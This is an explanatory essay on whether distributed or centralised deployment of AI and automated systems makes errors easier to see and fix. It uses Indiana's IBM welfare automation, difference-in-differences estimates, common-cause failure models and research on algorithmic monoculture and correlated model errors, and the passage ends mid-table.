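# Local and Distributed Deployment of AI Systems: Are Errors Easier to See and Correct?

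## What does it mean to run an AI system locally instead of on one platform?

Any organisation that adopts an AI system has to decide who will run it, and for how many people. A national government can run one system for everybody, or it can let states, cities or hospitals run their own. The decision affects cost, equal treatment, and what happens when the system makes a mistake, because the people who notice the mistake often can't fix it themselves.

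A universal platform is one AI system that a single operator runs and updates for all users in all places. In distributed deployment, separate operators or jurisdictions run AI systems, and each can configure, change or stop its own. An operator is the organization that runs a system and decides how to use it, whether or not it built the system. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own authority to make or enforce rules, such as a city, state or country.

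A hypothetical country of fifty states wants software to check claims for housing benefit. The software compares each claim with payroll records and gives it a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that the claimant has understated their income. A caseworker looks into claims with high scores before any money goes out. If a national ministry runs the software, every claim in the country goes through the same program, every claim scoring above 70 goes to a caseworker, and a change the ministry's engineers make one night applies everywhere the next morning. If fifty state agencies each run their own checker, one might flag claims at 70, another with few caseworkers might flag them at 90, and a third might switch the software off after a month's trial.

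The second version may be closer to one system than to fifty. If all fifty agencies bought from the same vendor, each has its own settings but they share a single model, and a flaw in that model affects all of them.

### Layers and arrangements

A deployed AI system has five layers, each of which can be central or distributed largely independently of the others. The first is the model, the trained component that turns a claim into a score. The second is the application around it, with its settings for the threshold, the instructions and the caseworker's screen. The third is the data, which includes both the past cases used to train the model and the records the software draws on for each new claim. The fourth is the authority to stop the system. The fifth is the law, which covers who qualifies for the benefit and how an agency may use AI.

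The authority to stop using a system is the easiest to see in isolation. In *Subnational Practices in AI Policy*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Klaus and Polsky (2023) found that American governments took opposite approaches to generative AI in the same year. Boston's guidelines encouraged staff to experiment with it, while Maine's information technology office barred it from state business for at least six months to assess the risks. Both governments could make these decisions without having built the models.

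The idea of splitting a service this way is older than AI. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), writing about city government, separated the provision of a public service from its production. Their example was Lakewood, a city near Los Angeles that incorporated in 1954 and bought its municipal services from the county under contract. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous patrol, with support services, at a set price. Lakewood decided how much policing its residents would get and the county produced it, though a city in Lakewood's position could also do the work itself. A state agency that licenses a vendor's model is in roughly the same position. But Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued that a buyer can hold a producer to account to the extent that it can measure performance, and they admitted that policing is hard to measure. Arrest counts mean little without knowledge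 of local conditions, and flag counts from a benefit checker have the same weakness.

Four combinations of the layers matter most for the handling of errors.

| Arrangement | Model | Settings and data | Who can stop it | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one operator | One | The operator's | The operator, for everyone | Usually one set of rules |
| One model, many operators | One, common to all | Each operator's own | Each operator for its own place; the supplier for everyone | One set or several |
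| Many models, many operators | Different from place to place | Each operator's own | Each operator for its own place | One set or several |
| One platform, many regulators | One | The operator's, perhaps adjusted by place | The operator for everyone; each regulator within its territory, if the law allows | Several sets |

When many operators run the same model, the system is hard to classify, since a minister would see many operators and call it distributed, while an engineer would see one model and call it centralised. The model in this case is a shared component, meaning a model, dataset, vendor product or update that several deployments have in common.

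One platform with many regulators distributes little except the law and some of the power to stop. The European Union's AI Act, as Klaus and Polsky described it in 2023, before its final text, left enforcement to national governments, so a company with one product for the whole continent would answer to many authorities. Whether a regulator's order changes the product everywhere or only in one country depends on whether the operator can run different versions side by side. (Who ought to write such rules in the United States, the states or Congress, is a dispute of its own.)

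### Which errors can people see, and which can they fix?

An error is an output, or a decision based on one, that differs from what the applicable rule requires given the true facts of the case. Suppose the benefit checker multiplies a fruit picker's August pay by twelve and scores her as a probable cheat, although she earned nothing from November to May. The score is an error, and if the caseworker trusts it and refuses her claim, the refusal is an error too.

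This definition requires a standard, and some services have no standard that everybody accepts. For *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on public space in Montréal, Mushkani (2026) retrained an image generator on the preferences of community organisations and asked residents to compare its pictures with those of the original model. Residents favoured the retrained model in 700 of 2,100 judgments and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100. If two cities configure such a tool differently, the difference alone is not evidence that either made a mistake. Mistakes are easier to identify in benefit claims, because a statute defines income.

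A shared error comes from a component that several deployments use, so it appears in all of them. If the vendor wrote the multiply-by-twelve formula into its product, all fifty agencies inherit it. A local error arises from one place's data, settings or use of a system. For example, if one state's employers report pay every two weeks but a technician there has set the software to expect weekly figures, every claimant in that state appears to earn double, and claimants in other states are unaffected.

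A universal platform can have local errors too. The same fortnightly payroll file would do the same damage to the same state if it were sent to the national ministry. But distribution puts more people in charge of the settings, so fifty agencies have fifty chances to get the payroll interval wrong, while a ministry that handles the conversion itself has fewer.

An error is visible if someone able to act can tell that it is happening. "Able to act" is a fairly low bar. A caseworker meets it if she can override a score or take the matter to a superior who will listen. A claimant's knowledge that the computer is wrong does not make the error visible in this sense if her letters go unanswered. An error is correctable if someone has the means, the authority and the incentive to fix it. All three are necessary, and different people often hold them.

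The people who can see an error may not be the people who can correct it. State caseworkers may notice that fruit pickers get flagged every autumn but be unable to rewrite the vendor's formula. They can ignore the scores or persuade the agency to switch the checker off, but the agency then loses whatever the software did well. The national ministry could fix the formula in an afternoon, but its engineers watch a national flag rate, which has not changed in a year and so doesn't show the error.

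Incentives also affect whether errors are reported, and organisation charts don't show them. In *The arrogance of optimism*, a working paper on public administration, Landau and Chisholm (1988) started from the premise that every organisation is prone to error, and argued that failures are unlikely to go away unless someone deliberately searches for them. They wrote that organisations tend instead to suppress failures and punish the people who report them. In the Vietnam War, one of their examples, officials were rewarded for positive reports that bore little resemblance to events. The argument doesn't favour small operators over large ones. A state agency that has just spent its technology budget on a checker also has reasons to avoid hearing about the checker's failures with fruit pickers.

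### Where the case for distribution comes from

The best-known argument comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). A 1925 Oklahoma law required a licence to make and sell ice, and let a state commission refuse one where the existing supply was adequate. The Supreme Court sided with Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, and barred enforcement of the law, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts. Brandeis wrote that economists disagreed about the cause of the Depression and that human judgment is "at best fallible". He argued that science and invention had advanced by trial and error, so the courts should let governments proceed in the same way. A "single courageous State" could serve as a laboratory and try an experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

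The argument assumes that one state's mistakes stay within that state, but they are not contained much if its neighbours buy the same model. It also assumes that somebody learns from the result. Brandeis did not explain this second assumption, and later researchers have had to test it.

Another objection to Brandeis's argument is that Oklahoma's experiment itself denied private businesses the right to experiment, as Michael Giberson (2012) observed on the economics blog Knowledge Problem. Brandeis acknowledged that the law fostered monopoly by design, but he argued that a public commission could end the monopoly, and so the experiment, whenever the public interest required it. The objection still applies to AI. A state that imposes one benefit checker on all its counties may see this as a local experiment, even though it puts every county on the same platform.

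The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a reason to expect that a central operator will miss things. Writing about economic planning, he argued that much of the knowledge needed for a good decision concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and exists only in pieces scattered among the people on the spot. A central authority works from statistics, which have to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. The national flag rate, for example, counts a fruit picker together with millions of other claimants.

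Hayek gave central expertise a larger role than people who cite him sometimes acknowledge. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to assemble scientific knowledge, and building a good model is mostly scientific work. He also held that the "man on the spot" cannot decide from local knowledge alone and needs to hear about changes elsewhere. In markets, prices carry that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without ever learning why. Public agencies that run AI systems have no equivalent signal, so when the software in one state starts misreading payslips, other agencies will learn of it only if someone writes a report and they read it.

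Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren came closer to describing how such news might travel. They were answering reformers who wanted one big authority to replace the many governments in a large metropolitan area. They called the existing arrangement polycentric, meaning that it had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent of each other. (Polycentric governance now usually means governance by several partly independent centres of authority, none of which controls the rest.) Where local governments are close together and publish information about their performance, residents can compare them, which puts pressure on those that perform worse. The mechanism fails without the published information, or where one government's decisions have large effects on people outside it, which economists call spillovers. Pasadena, for example, could not control its smog because the smog covered southern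 California. The three wrote that "No a priori judgment can be made" between a polycentric system and a single jurisdiction.

Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, drew an argument from engineering in his 1969 article on redundancy and duplication in government. He described a pilot who landed despite a rudder problem by using other features of the aircraft, and he credited the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that a plan becomes an experiment as soon as an agency puts it into effect, and that without "controls" nobody can determine which course is best. He concluded that in an organisation with the minimum possible number of parts, "error could not be detected". The blog applies this point to the F-35 fighter, a single programme with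 no rival to compare it with.

Fifty benefit agencies offer only one of Landau's two ideas. Distributed deployment gives each agency others to compare with, but it does not by itself provide a backup. On an airliner, a spare part takes over the work of a broken one, but when one state's checker fails, no other state processes its claims.

### AI localism

The present-day version of the argument is called "AI localism". Stefaan Verhulst of the GovLab, a research centre in New York, and Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, use the term for the governance of AI by cities, states and other bodies below the national level. *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) contrasts it with "AI globalism", the pursuit of worldwide principles through bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations.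 They argue that global institutions can publish principles but cannot enforce them. They give the example of the 2022 Global Citizens' Assembly on Climate, whose declaration included seven high-level statements of one sentence each, and find it hard to name any concrete effect.

Local governance, in their account, draws on knowledge of context, which matters because the effects of AI in a hospital or a school differ from region to region. It builds trust because residents can watch decisions and influence them. It can earn a "social licence", a community's informal consent, which goes beyond legal compliance. It also suits citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents have time to study a question and agree on proposals. They want a model with several layers and do not reject global rules.

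The GovLab's database of 153 examples of AI localism is good evidence of local action, but it doesn't show how well that action works. Most of the claimed benefits also concern legitimacy rather than finding mistakes. An assembly could write excellent rules for a benefit checker without anyone discovering how the checker treats seasonal pay. Mushkani proposes more specific mechanisms, arguing that cities should govern the "algorithmic layer" of public space as they govern streets, with audits, periodic recommissioning of AI systems and a way for residents to seek redress. These powers would let a city find and fix errors, provided that it has staff who can use them.

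### The case for one platform

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren defended dividing local government among many authorities, but they also supplied some of the best arguments for a single operator. They accepted that a large authority suits harbours, mass transit and water supply, and that small cities may have to share a machine for painting lines on roads or jointly hire people with uncommon and expensive skills. Testing an AI system properly is one of those skills. A ministry that runs one system needs one team of testers, whereas fifty agencies running their own systems would each need a team or go without proper testing.

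Another attraction of a national checker is that it treats people uniformly. Two fruit pickers with identical payslips get the same score even if they live in different states. If fifty state agencies each set their own threshold, one of the pickers may lose her rent money because her state chose 70.

When the ministry's engineers correct the formula, the correction applies to every claimant in the country. A vendor with fifty customers can publish the same correction on the same day, but each agency has to install it and check it against its own settings, and a few will take months. The ministry's engineers first have to learn that the formula is wrong, though, and this may take longer because seasonal workers are a small share of its claims.

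## Why can comparing places reveal an error that a single platform hides?

A ministry that launches new benefits software nationwide on a single day can compare results only with those from before the launch. Unemployment, rents and eligibility rules may also have changed over the same period, so if enrolment falls, the ministry can't tell how much of the fall the software caused. It also has little reason to look for errors if enrolment holds steady.

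In an invented example, a country has 1,000,000 people on housing benefit. A recession raises enrolment by 20% everywhere, and in the same year the ministry launches a faulty tool that removes 15% of the people who would otherwise be enrolled. Enrolment ends the year up 2% (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02), and the minister concludes that the launch went well. Without the tool there would have been 1,200,000 claimants, so 180,000 people are missing, but nobody can tell from the national total.

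If only half the states had received the tool, enrolment there would have risen by 2% while enrolment in the other half rose by 20%. The states without the tool are a comparison group, meaning places without the system, or with a different one, against which analysts can measure its effects. They went through the same recession, so their 20% rise is an estimate of what would have happened in the other states without the tool. Dividing 1.02 by 1.20 gives 0.85, which matches the 15% loss. The calculation reveals that there is a fault, but an engineer or a caseworker still has to find it.

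### Difference-in-differences

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The analyst measures the change over time in the places that got the system and subtracts the change over the same period in the places that didn't. Comparing each group with its own past removes permanent differences between the groups, and the subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both equally. To estimate a proportional effect, analysts subtract logarithms: ln 1.02 − ln 1.20 = −0.163, which corresponds to a loss of 15%.

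The method assumes that, without the system, both groups would have changed by the same proportion, even if they started at different levels. This assumption is called parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe how the places that got the system would have changed without it. Suppose the ministry had given its tool to farming states, where the recession would have raised enrolment by only 10%. Enrolment there would end at 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of its old level, and an analyst who compared this with 1.20 elsewhere would report a loss of 22% instead of the true 15%. If the recession had instead raised enrolment in the farming states by 41%, both groups would have grown by about 20% and the tool would have looked harmless.

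Analysts usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the launch. The longer they did, the more believable it is that they would have continued to without the launch, but a recession that begins after the launch can still hit one group harder.

### Indiana's welfare automation

Indiana produced a real comparison of this kind by accident. In December 2006 the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP (food stamps), TANF (cash aid for poor families with children) and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes). The system used rule-based automation and call centres, not machine learning. Previously, one caseworker had guided each family through the process. Under the new system, people applied online or by telephone, and software queued tasks for whichever worker was free. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's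 2,200 employees moved to IBM, but the state still made the final decision on eligibility.

The project was meant to replace a distributed system. In a brochure promoting its own work on the project, IBM described 107 local offices that had each worked independently with their own procedures, and gave error rates of 15% for food stamps and as high as 25% for TANF. Those figures combine benefits wrongly paid and benefits wrongly refused. Indiana's rate of wrongly closing or denying food-stamp cases was below the national average from 2001 to 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011).

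The new system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. Officials left the most populous counties until later because they expected a harder transition there. The state formally halted the expansion in January 2009, when 59 of its 92 counties and 48% of its caseload were on the system. It cancelled the contract later that year.

*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how the process went wrong. A single missing document could be enough for a denial, and the notices never specified the mistake. About 11,000 documents sat unprocessed in December 2007, and by early 2009 about 283,000 had been lost. Call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denials to make their processing times look better. One woman lost her benefits after missing her renewal interview because she was in hospital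 with terminal cancer, although she had called to explain.

### What the comparison measured

The two economists had administrative records covering nearly 3 million recipients, linked to federal tax records. Their main model for average effects was

log(y_ct) = μ_c + λ_t + βD_ct + γX_ct + ε_ct

where y is enrolment in county c in month t. The term μ absorbs whatever is permanently different about a county, and λ absorbs whatever happened to all counties in a given month. D equals 1 once a county has the IBM system and 0 otherwise, so β is the difference-in-differences estimate. X contains population figures by age, race and sex, and ε is the remaining error. A second version estimated a separate effect for each quarter before and after automation, which showed how the gap grew and shrank.

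| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect after one year | Average over three years | Four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −10% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| TANF | 6 months | −24% | −19% | No gap left |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −3% | −2% |

The raw Medicaid figures resemble the invented example. Enrolment in the automated counties grew more slowly than in the other counties but never dropped sharply after any of the three waves, so someone who looked only at the automated counties would have had trouble seeing a problem. The food stamp figures were mixed. Six months after automation, the share of people receiving food stamps had fallen by 10% in the first 12 counties but by 3% or less in the later ones, where the Great Recession was pushing applications up.

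The system harmed the three programmes to very different degrees. TANF recipients are poorer on average and might have coped less well with the paperwork, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5%, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing, close to the pattern among all existing recipients. Since the same people kept one benefit and lost another, the main cause was probably the renewal process. Someone who has to prove her eligibility every six months has twice as many chances to lose a benefit over a missing payslip as someone who renews once a year.

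### Who lost benefits

After automation, the system removed some of the neediest food stamp recipients at renewal, but averages alone would have hidden this. The people still receiving food stamps had slightly lower past incomes and higher disability rates than recipients in the other counties, which would suggest that the system was concentrating help on people who needed it more. Wu and Meyer separated people entering the programme from those leaving it. New entrants in the automated counties had past incomes 8.9% lower than new entrants elsewhere, so the applicants who had given up or been turned away were mostly better off. But people who left the programme also had lower incomes than their counterparts elsewhere, by 7.9%, and their disability rates were 5.1% higher. High-poverty counties also had larger losses.

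Some of the people who left the rolls may not have been eligible, so the fall in enrolment isn't a count of errors. The share of food-stamp cases that received too much money fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 relative to the rest of the country, as the state had wanted. The public audit files identify states but not counties, so Wu and Meyer couldn't compare error rates between automated and other counties. They base their view that the system wrongly removed many eligible people on who left and on accounts of lost documents and unanswered calls. This evidence seems persuasive to me only about the direction of the effect, since no table in the study gives the number of wrongful denials.

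Bhardwaj and Tabak also used the same rollout to trace what happened to households afterwards. In *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, they matched the rollout with consumer credit records and found more debts in collection, more bankruptcy filings and lower credit scores.

### How far to trust the estimate

The automated counties were smaller, poorer and more rural than the others, which would weaken the comparison if the two groups had also been following different trends. Food-stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years before the rollout, through recessions and booms, and unemployment followed similar trends in both before and after it. Wu and Meyer dropped the 26 counties with severe flooding and got nearly the same results.

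Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM didn't administer, where there should have been no effect. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely changed, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, which pays cash to poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by a statistically significant 2 to 3%. They suggest that people who no longer met a caseworker stopped hearing about other benefits. This is plausible, but the fall is about as large as the lasting Medicaid gap, so a small unrelated drift in the automated counties could explain both.

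The Medicaid result has another weakness. IBM's system started in groups of neighbouring counties at once, and neighbours tend to have good and bad years together, so the 59 counties provide less evidence than 59 independent cases would. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this by treating the state as six regions, the Medicaid effect was no longer statistically significant. The three-year effects on food stamps and TANF remained significant, though only at the 10% level. The evidence for a large early loss of food stamps and TANF is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Medicaid enrolment stayed down for years.

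### What people knew at the time

Claimants and officials knew something was wrong long before anyone had these estimates. In a 2010 court filing reported by the Indianapolis Business Journal, the state's lawyers wrote that the agency saw problems soon after the first rollout and suggested a delay, but that IBM promised expanding would bring economies of scale. The state was suing IBM by then, and its officials had publicly praised the project in 2008.

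In the summer of 2008, federal food-stamp officials recommended a delay. Government Technology's *Indiana Welfare Automation Project Experiences Growing Pains* (2008) reported that before the change, the automated counties had approved 85% of applications within 30 days, and that they now approved fewer than half in that time. Officials could see this without a comparison group, because an application that misses a deadline is late regardless of the economy. Enrolment was harder to interpret. Mitchell Roob, who ran the state agency, told the magazine he was "honestly befuddled" by a 6% drop in food stamps in Madison County, which also had the state's highest participation in a new health plan.

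Statewide totals would not have helped him much. The Indiana Division of Family Resources' *Monthly Management Report* (2008) counted 128,200 TANF recipients in July 2007 and 125,800 a year later, a fall of less than 2%. Most of the automated counties had been on the system for only a few months by then, and the rest of the state wasn't on it.

One critic, former county welfare director Glenn Cardwell, did compare places. His figures appeared in a news report quoted in Animals Within Animals' blog post *welfare privatization halted* (2008). Medicaid enrolment had fallen by more than 4% in the first 12 counties since May 2007 and risen by 2.7% in the other 80, a gap of about 7 percentage points. The calculation was rough because 47 of those 80 counties had also moved to the new system that spring, but it got the direction of the difference right 15 years before Wu and Meyer's paper.

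The state ended the project because of complaints and poor performance. It stopped expanding the project after complaints about lost documents, slow approvals, long waits on the phone and cancelled benefits, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana cancels $1.3B welfare contract*. Governor Mitch Daniels had championed the contract, but when he cancelled it he conceded that people who had raised concerns about service quality "were correct", eWeek reported.

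IBM blamed the recession for the difficulties. Comparing counties can test part of that defence, because the recession reached the other counties too. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary, *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), the state's Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have used the downturn, natural disasters or a surge in health-plan applications to excuse IBM, because the contract gave the company ways to deal with them. The judges therefore did not need to estimate what enrolment would have been without the system.

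Much of the enrolment analysis could have come sooner. Wu and Meyer got nearly identical results from county totals that the state agency already held, and by the end of 2008 the first counties had been on the system for a year. Only the analysis of who entered and who left needed the linked individual records.

### When comparison fails

Indiana's counties weren't independent operators, so the case is weaker evidence for distributed deployment than it first appears. The state hired one contractor to run a single system, and the useful variation came from the order in which counties received it. A central operator can create the same variation by releasing its system in stages. The variation lasted only because the project collapsed. The three waves of the rollout came within seven months, and between 82% and 87% of the main estimate comes from comparing automated counties with counties that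 never got the system. If the rollout had continued to all 92 counties, that comparison group would have disappeared.

Independent operators would also be harder to compare because they choose when to adopt a system. A county that buys software because its offices are overwhelmed was probably already following a different trend from its neighbours. Some places have no good match. Wu and Meyer left out Marion and Lake, the two most populous counties, which belong to the Indianapolis and Chicago metropolitan areas and held 32% of the state's food-stamp cases. Their estimates therefore don't cover what the system would have done there.

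Comparison also requires records that are consistent across places. Indiana's counties had such records because one state agency kept the data. When Wu and Meyer looked beyond the state, they could compare only food stamps, since state TANF records were of doubtful quality and older Medicaid records were hard to obtain. The wider food stamp comparison supported the county result. Adding border counties in neighbouring states barely changed the estimate, and a weighted mixture of other states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, showed a gap of about 10% between Indiana's actual and expected enrolment. That figure should be lower than the county estimate because about half of Indiana's caseload never moved to the system.

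If every place adopts a tool with the same flaw, comparing them won't reveal it, however many operators there are. If the tools' errors only partly overlap, the comparison understates the harm. In the invented recession, if the comparison states had bought a different tool that wrongly removed 10% of claimants, the analyst would divide 0.85 by 0.90 and report a loss of about 6%. The true loss would be 15% in the states being studied and 10% in the comparison states.

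Some errors are also too rare to noticeably change a county's total. IBM's process required a deaf applicant to complete a telephone interview, which considerably delayed her benefits. No comparison of enrolment figures would have revealed this problem, which emerged through individual accounts in the later court case.

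## Do separate operators really make separate mistakes?

Separate operators help expose an error only if some of them avoid it, which depends on how much their systems have in common.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to work out the consequences. They developed it for backup equipment such as the emergency pumps of a power station, where one flood can stop every pump at once. In the beta-factor model, each of n systems fails with probability p. A fraction β of that probability comes from causes that hit all the systems together, and the rest comes from causes that hit each system separately. The chance that all of them fail is roughly

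βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

In an invented example, ten states run their own benefit checkers. Each checker has a 0.1 probability of mishandling a given type of case, such as seasonal pay or two part-time jobs, and 30% of that probability comes from a component all ten share. The shared component therefore makes all ten fail together with a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The chance that all ten fail for separate reasons is 0.07¹⁰, which is too small to matter, so the total probability is about 0.03. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

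| Number of checkers | Chance that all fail, independent errors | Chance that all fail, 30% from a shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.030 |

A second checker helps a lot, a third helps slightly, and the other seven add almost nothing. Halving the faults in the shared component would help more than adding a hundred states.

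On the same figures, each checker mishandles about ten out of 100 types of case, of which three are the same in every state and seven are its own. Analysts can find the seven by comparing states, because most other states handle those cases correctly. The comparison would miss the other three, because they lower enrolment equally everywhere. Agreement between the states isn't much reassurance either. If each checker gives a yes-or-no answer, all ten agree on about half the types of case, and about 6% of those unanimous answers are wrong. To find the shared errors, analysts have to compare the ten states with places that use a different product, or check the answers against claimants' actual circumstances.

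The model is crude because it assumes each cause of error affects either every system or only one, while a real flaw may affect four states out of ten. The 30% figure is also invented. The true share depends on what operators buy and how much the competing products differ.

### Shared suppliers

American states run their own benefit programmes, but many hire the same contractor to build the software. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that 25 states had awarded Deloitte contracts, worth at least $6 billion in total, for systems that determine eligibility for Medicaid and often for other benefits. These systems mostly apply written rules and don't learn from data. Each state has its own contract and rules, so a fault in one state's system won't necessarily exist in another's, and we can't infer β from the number of contracts. But an analyst who compares two of these states may be comparing systems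 that run the same software.

Private employers and universities also share suppliers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, cited a 2021 figure of 700 companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100, using the hiring software vendor HireVue. They also quoted an estimate that five to ten prominent vendors, with very similar methods, supplied the algorithms American colleges use to manage enrolment.

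### Why operators choose the same system

An operator usually has good reason to adopt a system that others already use, because it works better than anything the operator could build. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this choice can be right for each operator and still leave all of them worse off. They studied algorithmic monoculture, in which all or most decision-makers in a domain use the same algorithm. The opposite is algorithmic polyculture, in which decision-makers use different ones.

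In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can observe that value, so each relies on a ranking that contains random errors. A firm can use its own human evaluator or buy an algorithm that ranks more accurately. The two firms' evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

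Suppose Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 5 and Cal is worth 0. Every ranking is either correct or mistakenly puts Ana last, after Ben and then Cal. Human evaluators make this mistake 20% of the time, and the algorithm makes it 5% of the time.

If both firms use their own evaluators, neither firm hires Ana only when both evaluators make the mistake, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the algorithm, neither hires her whenever it makes the mistake, which happens 5% of the time. The firms get a total value of 15 if they hire Ana and Ben, and 5 if they miss Ana and hire Ben and Cal. The expected total is therefore 14.6 with two evaluators and 14.5 with the shared algorithm.

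The firms choose the algorithm anyway, as their expected payoffs show.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 7.300 | 7.075 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.825 | 7.250 |

The 7.075 is what the firm can expect on average when it uses its evaluator and its rival uses the algorithm. Half the time the firm hires first and expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Half the time it hires second. It gets Ben if the algorithm was right and has an 80% chance of getting Ana if the algorithm was wrong, so it expects 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.15. The average of 9 and 5.15 is 7.075.

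The algorithm gives the firm a higher payoff in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 7.25, less than the 7.30 it would have had if neither had adopted it. The total is highest, at 14.9, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other keeps its evaluator, but the second firm would gain by switching.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms prefers whatever its rival does, although the two together would hire better people without it. This holds for any ranking process that meets two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. Formally, E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two candidates in one ranking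 and σ₁ is the value of the top candidate in the other. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the firm would rather use its own evaluator, because once the rival has hired the algorithm's first choice, an independent ranking is worth more than the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either when its rival uses the algorithm. But a firm with an evaluator would do better if its rival also used an evaluator, because that rival would take the best candidate less often. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. If the algorithm is then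 made very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both still do worse than if neither used it.

The loss is often small. In one calculation with three firms, each gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another example with two firms, the total falls by about 4%. The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the invented case, an algorithm that missed Ana only 3% of the time would do better than two independent evaluators. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm does no harm. Under some distributions of error, a firm even does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

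The theorem applies only partly to public agencies. It explains why fifty state agencies might all buy the most accurate checker on the market. But the harm in the model arises because two firms pick from the same pool, where a firm judging independently can pick a candidate the other has missed. Ohio's agency doesn't review claims that Indiana has refused. For benefit claims, a more accurate shared model reduces total errors, but the states lose the chance to notice the remaining ones by comparing themselves with each other.

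### Different programs with the same faults

Buying from different suppliers would solve the problem if different products failed on different cases. An early test of this idea used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases.

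Most of the versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the tests, two or more versions failed together, far more often than if their errors had been independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 versions failed. The programs had no code in common, so a shared component can't explain this. Some inputs were hard, and programmers who worked separately made mistakes on the same ones. No more than eight versions failed on any test, however, so writing the program many times did produce useful variety.

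Bommasani and colleagues carried out a similar test with machine learning. They introduced a measure of outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every system. It divides the share of people whom all k systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed people independently:

H = P(all k systems fail the same person) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

where f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, and so on. If two checkers are each wrong about 10% of claimants, independence implies that both are wrong about 1%. If both are in fact wrong about 3%, H is 3. Dividing by the expected share matters because two inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance.

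Their experiments on training data used 1,000 German credit records and American census data on 3.6 million people. In one version, all the models learned from the same sample of records, while in the other, each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, so an agency that looked only at accuracy would not have seen any difference. But the models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, partly because people whom every model fails are rare and their number varies a lot between runs.

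Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, leads to shared failures. They used photographs of celebrities to build models that detect earrings and necklaces. They expected models built on CLIP, a shared image model, to fail on the same photographs more than models trained from scratch would, but the failures of the models trained from scratch overlapped more. One possible reason is that CLIP had learned from a much larger collection of images, so the models based on it were less likely to pick up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

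Failures also coincided more when developers froze the shared model and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. This held for both images and text. States that license the same model might therefore get somewhat different errors by retraining it on their own cases. But this evidence is old and comes from models that were tiny by current standards. It is also indirect, because the experiments measured whether models for different tasks failed together, not whether several versions of one benefit checker would.

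### Language models

Two large language models can get the same question wrong in different ways, so researchers can look for shared errors more precisely by checking whether the wrong answers match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
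|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
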